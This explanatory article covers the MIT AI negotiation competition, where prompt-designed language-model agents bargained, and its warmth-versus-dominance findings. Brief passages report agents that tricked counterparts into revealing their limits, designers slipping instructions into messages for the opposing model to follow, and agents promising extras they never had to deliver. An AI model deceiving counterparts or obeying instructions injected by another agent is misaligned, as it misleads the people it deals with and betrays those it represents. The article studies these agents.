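# Competitions between AI negotiating agents designed by prompt

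## What is a competition between negotiating agents?

In a competition between negotiating agents, people write instructions for large language models, and the models then bargain against one another without human help. Large language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The person who writes the instructions is the *designer*, the instructions are the *prompt*, and a model that negotiates by itself while following a prompt is an *agent*. The agent or person on the other side is the *counterpart*. The organisers choose what the agents bargain over, run the negotiations and rank the agents by the results.

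The main example is the MIT AI Negotiation Competition of early 2025, in which 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) is an early account of it, and the final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle large numbers of supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026), the business school that announced the published paper.

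### From prompt to agent

The organisers give each language model its side in the negotiation through a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the first message. Vaccaro and colleagues built theirs from three parts. The first was a preface that asked the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the advice that followed. The second gave the agent's role, such as buyer or landlord, and the facts of the case, including what the agent could do if the talks failed. The third was the designer's prompt. In pilot runs, agents followed their designers' instructions markedly better with the preface than without it.

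A second copy of the same model receives the same preface, the opposite role and another designer's prompt. The two copies take turns writing messages, which the software passes between them. The negotiation ends in a deal if they agree on terms, or in an *impasse* if one side walks away, which the standard instructions expressly allowed. Because both sides run on the same model, when one agent does better than another over hundreds of negotiations, the difference has to come from what their designers wrote.

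Some designers wrote prompts with pages of preparation and tactics, while the full prompt for one agent, entered under the name Loser, was "Be the worst negotiator possible".

### A small sale

Suppose Ana's agent is selling a used bicycle to Ben's agent. A shop has offered Ana $100 for the bicycle, and Ben can buy a similar one elsewhere for $180. Each party's fallback if there is no deal is called its BATNA, short for *best alternative to a negotiated agreement*. Ana gains from any price above $100 and Ben from any price below $180, so both prefer any price in between to no deal.

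At a price of $130, Ana is $30 better off than if she had gone to the shop. This is her *value claimed*, the price minus her BATNA. Ben's is his BATNA minus the price, or $50. The two always add up to $80, the width of the range, so every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. This kind of bargaining, over a single issue, is called *distributive*. At an impasse, each party falls back on its BATNA and claims nothing, so the $80 is lost.

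Negotiation textbooks often measure from the *reservation price* instead, the worst price a negotiator would accept. Vaccaro and colleagues preferred the BATNA because the scenario fixes it, whereas a reservation price depends partly on temperament. For example, Ben might refuse to pay more than $160 out of pride, even though the other bicycle costs $180.

Their transcripts show agents both missing good deals and accepting bad ones, so an agent that closes every deal is not necessarily a good bargainer. In one negotiation over a used chair, a store would pay the seller $40 and sell the buyer a similar chair for $120, so any price in between would have suited both. Loser, as the seller, asked for $200, never lowered the price, and let the buyer leave. In another sale of the chair, a buyer who could go to the same store agreed to pay $126 and got a small cushion as well. That was $6 more than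 the store's price, so the buyer claimed minus $6, not counting the cushion.

An agent's average result depends on how often it reaches a deal and on how much it claims when it does. An agent that claims $60 per deal but closes only half its negotiations averages $30. One that claims $45 and closes nine in ten averages $40.50. A designer who looks only at completed deals would pick the first agent, which has the lower average.

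The bicycle sale could also involve a second issue, delivery. Ben needs the bicycle tonight, so delivery is worth $40 to him, and Ana would drive it across town for as little as $10. Without delivery, a price of $130 gives Ana $30 and Ben $50, as before. With delivery and a price of $150, Ana claims $40 (the extra $50 over the shop's offer, less $10 for the drive) and Ben claims $70 (he pays $30 less than elsewhere and gets a delivery worth $40). Both do better, and the total grows from $80 to $110. Ana agreed to a delivery that cost her little and that Ben valued highly, and he paid a higher price in return. Negotiation scholars call such a trade *logrolling*. Bargaining over several issues that the parties value differently is *integrative*, and the sum of what both sides obtain is the *value created*.

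Integrative bargaining is difficult because neither side can see the other's figures. Ana's agent won't know that delivery matters unless it asks or Ben's agent says so, and once it knows, it can charge $39 for the trip. Revealing information helps the agents find the larger total, but the agent that reveals it risks getting only a small part of that total. A good prompt has to deal with both effects.

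### Axelrod's tournaments

The format is much older than language models. In 1979, Robert Axelrod invited 14 scientists who had worked on the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit computer programs to play it. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single play, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators do.

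Each pair of Axelrod's programs played the prisoner's dilemma 200 times in a row, so a program could respond to its opponent's previous move. The tournament was a *round robin*, in which every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Total points decided the ranking. Rapoport, Seale and Colman reprinted and re-analysed the scores in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015). Two programs that always cooperated would each earn 600 points from their match, and two that always defected would each earn 200. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won with an average of 504 points per match.

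Axelrod called a program *nice* if it was never the first to defect. The eight nice programs took the first eight places. The lowest-ranked of them scored 472 points, and the best of the others scored 401. "Nice" refers only to a program's moves, since the game has no words. A nice program may retaliate as soon as its opponent defects, as tit-for-tat does.

For a second tournament, Axelrod gave the entrants his analysis of the first but did not tell them how long the matches would be, so that nobody could plan a defection for the final move. Sixty-three strategies competed, and tit-for-tat won again. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists five properties that Axelrod credited for its success: it was nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving, simple, and free of envy.

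Tit-for-tat is not envious, and it can never outscore its opponent in a match. It won on total points by taking part in many profitable matches, but when Rapoport and colleagues re-ranked the first tournament by matches won, it came last. The two rankings were practically unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.10), which shows that the organisers' choice of scoring rule can matter as much as how the participants play.

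The MIT organisers borrowed this design openly. One of them, Jared Curhan, presented early results at a March 2025 summit of the Program on Negotiation (2025), a centre at Harvard Law School, with Axelrod as the panel's discussant. Curhan's abstract said that "nice" strategies had again played a surprisingly large part. The comparison needs care, because Axelrod's game was repeated and the MIT negotiations were one-shot. A program that defects on move 5 of 200 can be punished during the remaining 195 moves, and this is why niceness works in the repeated game. An agent that sells one chair to a buyer it will never meet again doesn't risk retaliation in later negotiations, although the buyer can still answer a stubborn offer with another or leave. If a friendly manner helps the agent, it must do so within that one conversation.

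### What a tournament adds

A tournament between negotiating agents collects strategies from many people who work separately and all want to win. If a researcher instead ran a model against a fixed opponent, the results would show the model's default habits or whatever strategies the researcher had thought to write down. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the MIT entrants came from more than 40 countries, and their experience ranged from none to extensive. Some of them found tactics that work only on machines. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these tactics as having emerged organically, and acknowledge that they did not test the range of such tactics systematically. Tournaments are good for finding strategies but much less useful for isolating why each one works, because two prompts usually differ in many ways at once.

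A competition also tests each strategy against opponents that have strategies of their own. At the same summit, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind presented Melting Pot, a contest that scores agents on how they cope with unfamiliar partners, and called research that leaves out the interaction between agents "solipsistic". The panel also heard about the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an established series of contests. In a round robin, every entrant faces the same field, so none can benefit from a lucky draw.

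### Rankings depend on who enters

Even when every agent faces the same field, the ranking can depend on who is in that field. Suppose the single-issue bicycle sale from earlier, with $80 to divide, has only two kinds of agent. Hard agents insist on $70, and soft agents take what they can get. Two soft agents get $40 each, a hard agent gets $70 from a soft one and leaves it $10, and two hard agents reach an impasse and get nothing. If a fifth of the field is hard, a hard agent averages $56 and a soft one $34. If four fifths are hard, a hard agent averages $14 and a soft one $16. Soft agents rank higher once more than three quarters of the entrants are hard, even though no agent's prompt has changed.

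Something like this happened in Axelrod's first tournament. The nice programs scored close to 600 against one another, so their ranking depended mostly on their scores against the other programs, especially two that Axelrod called "kingmakers". Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against one of these, written by Graaskamp, while no other nice program scored more than 433. When Rapoport and colleagues matched the eight nice programs only against one another, tit-for-tat tied with three others for last place.

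They also split the original 15 programs into three groups of five, in each of the 756,756 possible ways, and had the group winners play a final. Nice programs won 99.7% of these tournaments, but tit-for-tat, the original winner, won only 11%, well behind two other nice programs with 30% and 25%. This is a reason to put more trust in findings about what kind of agent does well than in which agent ranked first.

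The result of the second tournament has held up better, within limits. Knight and colleagues got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some strategies make random choices. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, third in the original, won 31%. Tit-for-tat still won most often when they added up to four outside strategies. In a field of 272 strategies, though, it finished outside the top 16, and the only original entry in that group was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports another large tournament, with 176 strategies and 50,000 repetitions, in which tit-for-tat never won.

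Knight and colleagues have a plausible explanation for tit-for-tat's earlier success. Entrants to the second tournament knew what had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated with it. As a result, the entrants cooperated on 75% of moves, and a program that reciprocated was unlikely to do badly. In the larger field, most of the leaders were strategies that researchers had trained by machine learning. These cooperated with one another and seem to have exploited the weaker entrants, which Axelrod did not list as a virtue.

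## How was the MIT competition run and scored?

The organisers of the MIT competition recruited designers through LinkedIn and negotiation courses around the world, and accepted everyone who applied. The Program on Negotiation described the entrants as negotiation experts, students and faculty. At least one worked for a company that supplies AI negotiation systems to large corporations, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. The often-quoted figure of 451 is the total number of agents entered in a preliminary round (254) and the prize round (197). Many designers entered an agent in each round.

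Before they began, the designers filled in questionnaires on their personality, mood and manner with other people. The prizes were public recognition, an online negotiation course and free admission to the summit where the organisers presented the results. There were also category prizes, such as one for the most value claimed, according to *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, an entrant's account on the blog of Pactum, whose software Walmart uses to renegotiate supplier contracts.

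The MIT competition took place online in February 2025, as Walsh confirms, though people often call it the 2024 competition. The organisers' instruction sheet gave the deadline for final prompts as Monday 10 February, and 10 February was a Monday in 2025 but a Saturday in 2024. The first version of the study gives a count of negotiations between the agents and human players "as of March 2024", which is almost certainly a slip for March 2025, the month of the summit.

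### From a lamp to an employment contract

Designers started in a *sandbox*, a practice environment where they could write several prompts and watch the resulting agents bargain over a used lamp. Each designer then submitted an agent to the preliminary round, where the agents bargained over a used table that the organisers had not announced in advance. This showed whether a prompt tuned to the lamp also worked on a different sale.

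In the preliminary round, agents reached deals in between 9% and 96% of their negotiations. Designers then received feedback comparing their agents with the others and had five days to revise them. They could practise in an improved sandbox with the same lamp sale and a new negotiation between a landlord and a tenant over several issues. The organisers warned them not to fit their prompts too closely to either case.

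Not every designer took the advice. An agent named Mr. Nice Guy was selling a chair in the prize round, but its instructions told it to offer the other side help in selling more tables to students, apparently a leftover from the preliminary round.

Vaccaro and colleagues compared the two prompts of 157 designers who entered both rounds. On average, the designers asked for less friendliness and more assertiveness in their revised prompts. The researchers suggest competitive pressure may have caused the change, since the designers had just seen how their agents ranked.

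The prize round had three exercises: the price of a used chair, a rental contract between a landlord and a tenant, and an employment contract. The designers had practised the first two kinds of negotiation but not the third. Even so, the rental contract was harder than the employment contract. Agents reached a deal in only 63% of the rental negotiations, compared with 69% of the employment ones, and the rental negotiations took much longer.

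### Where the 180,098 negotiations come from

Every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role (as buyer and as seller of a chair, for example). The 254 agents in the preliminary round therefore held 254 × 253, or 64,262, negotiations. The 197 agents in the prize round held 197 × 196, or 38,612, in each of three exercises, which brought the total across both rounds to 180,098.

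| Exercise | Agents | Negotiations | Deals reached | Average number of exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table (preliminary round) | 254 | 64,262 | 75% | 7.4 |
| Used chair | 197 | 38,612 | 68% | 10.4 |
| Employment contract | 197 | 38,612 | 69% | 12.6 |
| Rental contract | 197 | 38,612 | 63% | 19.9 |

Each pair of agents negotiated twice per exercise, once in each role. Vaccaro and colleagues write in places that each agent met every other "exactly once", but elsewhere they describe the two-role design, and their totals only work with it. An agent in the prize round therefore held 392 negotiations per exercise, or 1,176 across the three exercises. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) attributes "nearly 400" negotiations to the overall winner, which fits the count for a single exercise.

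The organisers had used the preliminary results to work out how many negotiations a reliable ranking needs. They drew random samples of different sizes from each agent's results, simulated 1,000 competitions at each size, and looked for the size at which the same prompt won at least 95% of the time. Between 100 and 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough. After the prize round they checked again and found that the top places settled after about 200, so luck in individual conversations can have had little influence on who came first. A different set of entrants could still have changed the order, as in Axelrod's tournaments.

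The first version of the study, also from 2025, gives smaller totals of about 120,000 negotiations and 253 participants. Its negotiation total probably covers the prize round alone, with 203 agents instead of 197 and with each agent also playing against itself. The analysis of the chair sale uses 82,418 results, two from each negotiation, so there were 41,209 negotiations, which is 203 × 203. Three exercises of this size come to 123,627. The fuller version dropped the self-play and added the table sale.

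The two versions also differ on some results. For example, an agent that tricked its counterparts into revealing their limits ranked first for value claimed in the first version and second in the fuller one. MIT Sloan's announcement of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* article gives over 180,000 negotiations, consistent with the fuller version, and participants from over 40 countries, compared with more than 50 in the first version.

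### One model on both sides

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model from OpenAI, which sponsored the competition by providing access to the model. The organisers set the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of each next word is, to 0.20. At zero, a model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. A setting of 0.20 is low, so an agent behaved fairly consistently from one negotiation to the next.

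Vaccaro and colleagues chose this combination because, in pilot tests, it followed the designers' prompts more faithfully than the other OpenAI models and settings they tried. It also fitted their budget and was fast enough to run the simulations overnight, so designers got their feedback in time. Faithfulness mattered because agents would all behave alike if the model ignored their prompts. But a model that readily follows its designer's instructions may also follow instructions that its counterpart slips into a message, and some designers took advantage of this.

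The preface that told the model to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation served the same purpose, but it could not remove what the model had learned in training. Loser, the agent with the one-line prompt, still opened its chair sale by justifying the price with what it had paid and mentioning the store that would buy the chair back, though its designer had written nothing about either. When prompts were short, much of what an agent did came from GPT-4o-mini's default behavior.

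The standard instructions also told every agent that it could walk away. This made stubbornness riskier, because the other side could leave. In the chair negotiations, 32% ended without a deal, although a price that suited both sides always existed. If the instructions had stressed the value of a deal over the right to leave, fewer negotiations might have failed and hard bargaining might have been more profitable. The experiment did not vary this instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

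The organisers did not repeat the tournament on another model. Vaccaro and colleagues compare what different models would have cost to run, and they offer the collected prompts for use in future simulations under other technical conditions. The results therefore cover only negotiations in which GPT-4o-mini played both sides.

### Scoring a price

In the table and chair sales, the organisers calculated value claimed as in the bicycle example, from the difference between the price and each side's BATNA. If the two sides reached no deal, both scored zero.

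In the chair negotiation, agents could divide $80, the difference between the store's buying price of $40 and its selling price of $120. Since every agent played both roles against the whole field, the average share of a completed deal had to be about $40. Agents closed 68% of these negotiations, so the average over all of them should be about $27, close to the reported $27.64. Individual agents averaged between $9.80 and $49.13. The organisers did not score value creation in price negotiations because every deal has the same total value.

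The formula counts only the price, so an agent could throw in extras without lowering its score. One agent included a cushion when it sold the chair for $126, and Mr. Nice Guy's prompt suggested offering to build the counterpart a website for free. In a real sale, the seller would have to supply the cushion and the buyer would have to build the website, or break a promise. Agents in the tournament did not have to deliver anything, and such offers may have helped some of them close deals or get better prices.

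### Scoring a contract

The rental and employment negotiations covered several issues, so the organisers gave each side points for the terms it obtained. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a deal and received 500, the value of its alternative, if the negotiation ended in an impasse. Value created was the sum of both sides' points, so an impasse counted as 1,000. A price negotiation without a deal counted as zero.

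In the employment negotiation, agents averaged between 2,457 and 3,772 points of value created. The figures from Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that deal rates explain this range more simply than the skill in integrative bargaining they emphasize. In their analysis, completed employment deals were worth about 4,290 points in total, and most came within about 90 points of that. If every deal was worth 4,290 points and every impasse 1,000, the agent with the lowest deal rate, 44%, would average about 2,450 points, and the agent with the highest, 84%, would average about 3,760. Both are within a dozen points of the reported extremes.

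The rental contract shows much the same pattern. Deals were worth about 5,460 points and varied somewhat more, but the lowest and highest deal rates (39% and 87%) again closely predict the lowest and highest averages. Agents differed in how often they reached a deal, but hardly in how good their deals were for the two sides together.

This may be because nearly all pairs found most of the available trades, or because the point tables left little to find. The 2025 account does not include the tables, so readers cannot tell which. In either case, a high score for value creation in this competition is mainly evidence that an agent avoided impasses.

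### Can a language model say how satisfied it is?

The organisers also measured the impression each agent made on its counterparts. They used the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire that Curhan and two colleagues published in 2006. It asks negotiators how they feel about the outcome, the process, the relationship and their own conduct. The agents filled it in after a negotiation, and each agent's *subjective value* score came from its counterparts' answers.

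A language model may not answer such a questionnaire as a person would, so Vaccaro and colleagues compared model answers with human ones. They took transcripts from another study, in which people negotiated with other people or with AI systems and then completed the questionnaire. They gave each transcript to a model without a designer's prompt and asked it to take the person's role and answer the same questions, without showing it the person's answers. Across 228 cases, the two sets of ratings correlated at r = 0.576, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

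The square of this correlation means that the model's ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in the human ones. A model can therefore roughly estimate from a transcript how satisfied the person was. Part of the agreement may come from whether the talks ended in a deal and on what terms, which is the most obvious information in any transcript. Vaccaro and colleagues do not separate that part from the rest. Showing whether the model also detects subtler things, such as resentment at how the other side behaved, would require a comparison among completed deals alone.

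The test also differed from the tournament in its conditions. It used a model with no designer's prompt, while the tournament agents had been told how to behave. An agent told to be ruthless, or to be grateful for everything, might answer the questionnaire in character. The people in the test also rated negotiations they had taken part in, whereas the tournament involved no human negotiators who could be pleased or offended. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that the agents' ratings likely reflect psychological dynamics that would appear among human negotiators. The correlation makes that plausible for broad differences in satisfaction, but it does not establish that people would rank the 197 agents as the other agents did, and it is not evidence about whether a model feels satisfied.

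The first version of the study includes a comparison closer to that question. It reports a correlation of 0.54 between AI ratings and ratings from people who had negotiated against the competition's own agents. That correlation is about the same strength, and the human and AI ratings could still differ just as much for particular agents.

An agent's score for subjective value, like its score for value creation, largely reflected how often it reached a deal. Agents that reached a deal were nearly always equally satisfied. In the chair sale, their ratings averaged about 5.7 and typically varied by only 0.15. Since the overall average there was 4.96 and 68% of negotiations ended in a deal, the average after an impasse must have been about 3.4. In the rental negotiation, it must have been about 2.3.

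### How the organisers chose an overall winner

The fourth measure, efficiency, was the number of turns an agent needed to reach agreement. Walsh lists it with value claimed, value created and subjective value, and writes that the winner had the best outcomes "across all performance indicators". However, Vaccaro and colleagues describe the winning prompt, NegoMate, as the best on the other three measures combined, and the business school Católica Lisbon names the same three in its summary of the results. Efficiency therefore seems not to have counted toward the overall ranking.

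None of these accounts gives the weights. Satisfaction must have weighed heavily, because the agent that tricked its counterparts was at or near the top for value claimed but in the bottom 4% for subjective value, and Vaccaro and colleagues write that this undermined its overall result. The weights may not matter much for first place. In the first version, NegoMate ranked in the top 7% on each of the three measures, so most ways of combining them would have placed it high. Lower in the ranking, agents with uneven results could move many places under a different formula.

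Whatever the weights were, closing a deal raised an agent's score on several measures. An agent that reached an impasse claimed no value in the chair sale and only 500 points in a contract negotiation. It also received the minimum for value created and left its counterpart dissatisfied. If an average agent had closed ten more chair sales in every hundred, on average terms, its value claimed would have risen by about $4 per negotiation and its subjective value by about 0.2. Agents typically differed from the average by about that much (the standard deviations were $4.59 and 0.21), so closing more deals, with no other improvement, would have put the agent well above average on both measures.

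## Did warm agents or dominant agents do better, and why?

Warm agents did better than cold ones in all four exercises, mainly because they closed more deals, though usually on slightly worse terms. Dominant agents got better terms in the chair sale and the employment negotiation, but their average result over all negotiations was clearly higher only in the chair sale. Vaccaro and colleagues found this by scoring every prompt for both traits and comparing the scores with the agents' performance.

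### How GPT-4.5 scored the prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* takes warmth and dominance from psychological research on how people perceive one another. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes the framework behind them, the *interpersonal circumplex*, which places people's behaviour towards others along these two axes. The same paper argues that the central ideas of negotiation theory map onto the axes, though not completely.

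Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5, a newer OpenAI model than the one that negotiated, rate each prompt's warmth and dominance from 0 to 100. *Warmth* was how far the prompt instructed the agent to be friendly and sympathetic and to understand the other side's needs without judgment. *Dominance* was how far it instructed the agent to be assertive and firm and to pursue its own interests. They told the model that a prompt could score high on both. Mr. Nice Guy, whose designer told it to thank its counterparts constantly, scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. Loser, which had a one-line prompt, scored zero for both.

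To check the scores, one of the researchers rated a random fifth of the prompts on the same scales. The agreement between the researcher and GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, out of a maximum of 1. The statistic ignores any constant gap between raters, such as the researcher rating every prompt ten points higher than the model did, but this does no harm because the analysis depends only on differences between prompts. A more important weakness is that the only human rater was a member of the research team, who presumably knew what the study was testing. Several outside raters would have made a stronger check.

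The definitions also cover more than an agent's manner. The instructions' examples of dominance include setting anchors (opening offers meant to pull the final price in one's favour), using one's BATNA as leverage, and answering counteroffers to one's own benefit. Negotiation courses teach these tactics, so a prompt full of competent advice could score as dominant even if its tone was mild. The examples of warmth include raising the counterpart's subjective value, which was one of the measures the organisers scored. Some prompts may therefore have scored as warm because their designers were trying to improve that measure.

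### What the regressions estimate

A regression is a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with one or more other quantities. For dollars, points and satisfaction ratings, Vaccaro and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

result = a + b × warmth + c × dominance + error

Here *b* is the average difference in results between two agents one point apart in warmth and equal in dominance, and *c* is the same for dominance. The error term covers everything else that affected a negotiation, such as the counterpart's prompt.

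Because a deal either happens or does not, they analyzed deals with a *logistic* regression, which estimates how the odds of a deal change with each trait. In the first version of the study, the warmth coefficient for the chair sale was 0.008, so an agent with 50 more points of warmth had about 1.5 times the odds of a deal (e^0.4). Around the average deal rate of 68%, that is a rise from about 63% to 72%.

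The chair sale produced 77,224 results, two for each negotiation, from only 197 prompts. If an agent did well for a reason unrelated to warmth, that reason affected all 392 of its negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues adjusted their margins of error for this, because treating every result as independent would have greatly overstated the evidence.

### Sizes of the effects

The table below compares two agents that are 50 points apart on one trait and equal on the other, by multiplying the coefficients in the fuller version by 50. A 50-point gap is large. The regression results imply that warmth scores had a standard deviation of roughly 22 points, so 50 points is about the distance between a rather cold prompt and a rather warm one. "Unclear" marks an estimate that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

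| Exercise | 50 more points of warmth, all negotiations | 50 more points of warmth, completed deals | 50 more points of dominance, all negotiations | 50 more points of dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6.00 | −$6.00 | −$1.00 (unclear) | +$0.50 (unclear) |
| Used chair | +$3.00 | −$1.00 (unclear) | +$3.00 | +$4.00 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points (unclear) | +28 points |
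| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | −17 points (unclear) | +10 points (unclear) |

Across all negotiations, the warmer agent gained between about 7% of the average result (in the employment negotiation) and 16% (in the table sale). But among completed deals only, it did worse in three exercises, and the difference in the chair sale was too small to be clear.

The deal rates explain the change of sign. By the same kind of calculation, the warmer agent's deal rate was about 20 percentage points higher in the table sale, 9 in the chair sale, 8 in the employment negotiation and 12 in the rental one. Dominance had no clear effect on the deal rate in the main analysis of any exercise.

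Dominant agents did not reach fewer deals on average, which is surprising because a firm bargainer ought to drive some counterparts away. The broad definition of dominance may partly explain this. If prompts that scored as dominant combined sensible advice with aggression, the advice could have offset some of the deals lost to aggression. In an additional analysis that included both sides' scores, dominance went with fewer deals on one side of the table sale but not the other. The average is also a poor guide to extreme cases such as The Art of the Deal, an openly ruthless agent whose counterparts often walked away, according to MIT Sloan.

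Warmth also raised the counterparts' satisfaction, but almost entirely because warmer agents reached more deals. Across all chair negotiations, a warmth score 50 points higher was associated with a satisfaction rating 0.25 higher. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the difference was about 0.01.

Warm agents created more value than cold agents across all the contract negotiations, but their completed deals were worth no more to the two sides combined. A 50-point increase in dominance reduced the total value of a completed contract by less than half a percent.

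Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether the effect of warmth depended on the level of dominance, and found no consistent sign that it did. By their estimates, a designer could therefore ask for both traits and get the benefits of each. In the chair sale, an agent 50 points higher on both would be expected to claim about $6 more per negotiation.

After the table sale, designers made their prompts less warm and more dominant, even though warmth had helped a lot in that sale and dominance had not clearly helped. A designer with only one agent could not easily tell from the feedback which trait had made the difference.

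### How a higher deal rate pays for worse terms

In the contract negotiations, an agent got 500 points if the talks failed, so its average result was:

expected points = P(deal) × points per deal + (1 − P(deal)) × 500

Suppose an agent earns 1,800 points when it makes a deal and 500 when it doesn't, and it closes 70% of its negotiations. It averages 0.70 × 1,800 + 0.30 × 500 = 1,410 points per negotiation. If making it warmer lowers its earnings per deal by 60 points, to 1,740, it has to close more than about 73.4% of its negotiations to do better than before (0.734 × 1,740 + 0.266 × 500 ≈ 1,410).

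The break-even point is so close to 70% because a deal is worth far more than an impasse. The warmer agent gains 1,240 points for each impasse it avoids (1,740 instead of 500), and earns only 60 points less on each deal it would have made anyway.

The value of warmth therefore depends on the payoff for an impasse. If an impasse were worth nothing, the warmer agent in this example would need to reach a deal in 72.4% of its negotiations to match the colder agent. It would need 75.7% if an impasse were worth 1,000 points and 87.5% if it were worth 1,500. At 1,600 points, it would need a deal every time, because a deal would bring it only 140 points more than an impasse.

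In the rental negotiation, a deal was worth about 2,730 points to each side on average, and agents closed 63% of their negotiations. Fifty more points of warmth lowered an agent's score by about 90 points per deal but raised its estimated deal rate to about 75%, above the roughly 66% needed to make up the loss. With these numbers, the formula gives a gain of about 200 points per negotiation, close to the 226 in the regression.

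If the landlord's and tenant's alternatives had each been worth about 2,170 points instead of 500, this gain would have disappeared, assuming the agents negotiated as before. In practice, agents with better alternatives might also walk away more readily. The advantage of warmth therefore depends partly on the organisers' decision to make an impasse worth so few points. A job candidate with no other offer would be in a similar position to these agents, but a candidate with an almost equally good offer elsewhere would have much less reason to accept worse terms to get a deal.

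### Tone or concessions?

A warm prompt might keep the other side talking because the messages are pleasant, or because the agent gives way. One of the published chair negotiations suggests that both can happen together. Mr. Nice Guy, the seller, opened at $100. The buyer, The Arctic Diplomat 2.0, replied that a local store had a similar chair for $120 and asked for a price closer to that, in effect offering more than the asking price. Mr. Nice Guy thanked the buyer and proposed to "meet in the middle" at $90. It then went down to $85 and accepted $80 "as a gesture of goodwill".

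The deal split the available value evenly, giving each side $40. A seller less inclined to agree with its counterpart might have noticed the buyer's mistake and accepted a price well above $100. Still, the seller did much better than Loser, which refused to move from $200 and got nothing.

The regressions cannot separate the effects of friendly language and concessions, because designers who asked for empathy in their prompts often asked for flexibility too. Warm agents got worse terms in three of the exercises, which suggests that they closed more deals at least partly by conceding more. If tone alone had mattered, a designer could have closed more deals by adding thanks and compliments to a firm bargaining plan, without accepting worse terms.

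Much of the benefit of an agent's warmth went to the other side. When Vaccaro and colleagues added the counterpart's traits to the regressions, a 50-point increase in the counterpart's warmth was associated with an agent claiming about $13.50 more value in the table sale, compared with $6 for the same increase in the agent's own warmth. In the rental negotiation, the figures were 325 and 228 points. The counterpart's warmth also had the larger association in the other two exercises. Both sides benefit when warmth leads to a deal instead of an impasse, but the counterpart also benefits from the warm agent's concessions.

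### What warm agents wrote

The researchers used software to count language features in the transcripts, such as expressions of thanks, questions, hedges ("maybe", "I think") and positive words. Agents that scored 50 points higher on warmth expressed thanks about 15 more times and asked about 20 more questions per hundred messages. Their messages were also slightly more positive and about two and a half words longer. Agents that scored 50 points higher on dominance expressed thanks about 15 fewer times per hundred messages, and their negotiations lasted about two exchanges longer.

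Gratitude, positive language and questions were also more common in negotiations that ended in a deal, while long conversations more often ended in an impasse. This fits the idea that a friendly manner helps agents agree, but some of the friendliness was probably a result of the deal. When Mr. Nice Guy accepted the $80, it thanked the buyer in the same message because they had a deal. Agents that cannot agree on a price also exchange more messages before one of them gives up, so a long conversation may be the result of a failing negotiation instead of the cause.

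The results give no evidence that warm agents' questions uncovered better trades. If the questions had made trades possible by revealing what the other side wanted, the contracts that warm agents completed should have been worth more to the two sides combined, and they were not. The questions may have kept the conversation friendly or helped the agents find a price that both could accept.

The two versions of the study differ on how dominant agents used language. In the first, dominant agents hedged less and asked more direct questions than others. In the fuller version, they hedged slightly more and did not clearly differ in how many questions they asked. The first version compared each trait separately with the share of messages that contained a feature, such as a hedge or a question, while the fuller one counted features per message and analyzed both traits together. Because these results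 changed with the method, they are weak evidence for any explanation of how dominant agents get better terms. Both versions found a link between warmth and gratitude.

### How far to trust the result

The designers chose how warm and dominant to make their agents, so these traits were not randomly assigned. A warm prompt might also have been longer, more detailed or written by a more experienced designer, and any of these could have raised the deal rate. Vaccaro and colleagues deliberately kept the regressions simple and did not control for such differences in the main analysis. In an extreme case, Loser counts as a cold agent with poor results, although it failed because its designer told it to.

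Warmth and dominance also explain very little of what happened in any single negotiation. In the tables of the first version, they together account for less than 1% of the variance in every outcome for which the researchers give this figure. The traits could still matter to an agent's average over 392 negotiations, which depends much less on the counterpart, the role and chance than a single result does.

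The published figures suggest that the two traits account for a little under a quarter of the differences between agents in the rental negotiation. The regression's predictions for the agents have a standard deviation of about 100 points, compared with 208 for their actual averages, and the square of that ratio is about 0.23. The same calculation gives about 27% for the employment negotiation and 10% for the chair sale. The traits therefore help predict an agent's ranking, but most of the differences between agents have other sources.

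The evidence from the price negotiations is less secure than that from the contracts. In the first version, neither trait had a statistically significant effect on value claimed in the chair sale, over all negotiations or in completed deals. In the fuller version, warmth became significant over all negotiations and dominance in both analyses. The estimates hardly changed. For example, the effect of dominance in completed deals went from about 7 cents per point to 8, but its margin of error fell by about two-thirds.

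The number of agents had fallen only from 203 to 197, and both versions describe the same method for adjusting the margins of error. The result therefore became significant because the reported margins of error were smaller, not because the effect was noticeably stronger. The researchers do not explain the change. The effects of warmth on contract points were clear in both versions.

### Experiments that set the traits directly

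A more direct test would take one prompt, change only its warmth or dominance, and compare the results. *Personality engineering with AI agents* proposes this as a research programme. An experimenter can give an AI agent a precise personality and keep it constant over thousands of negotiations, which is hardly possible with people. According to the paper, the evidence is mixed on whether negotiations between people, between AI agents, and between people and AI agents follow the same patterns.

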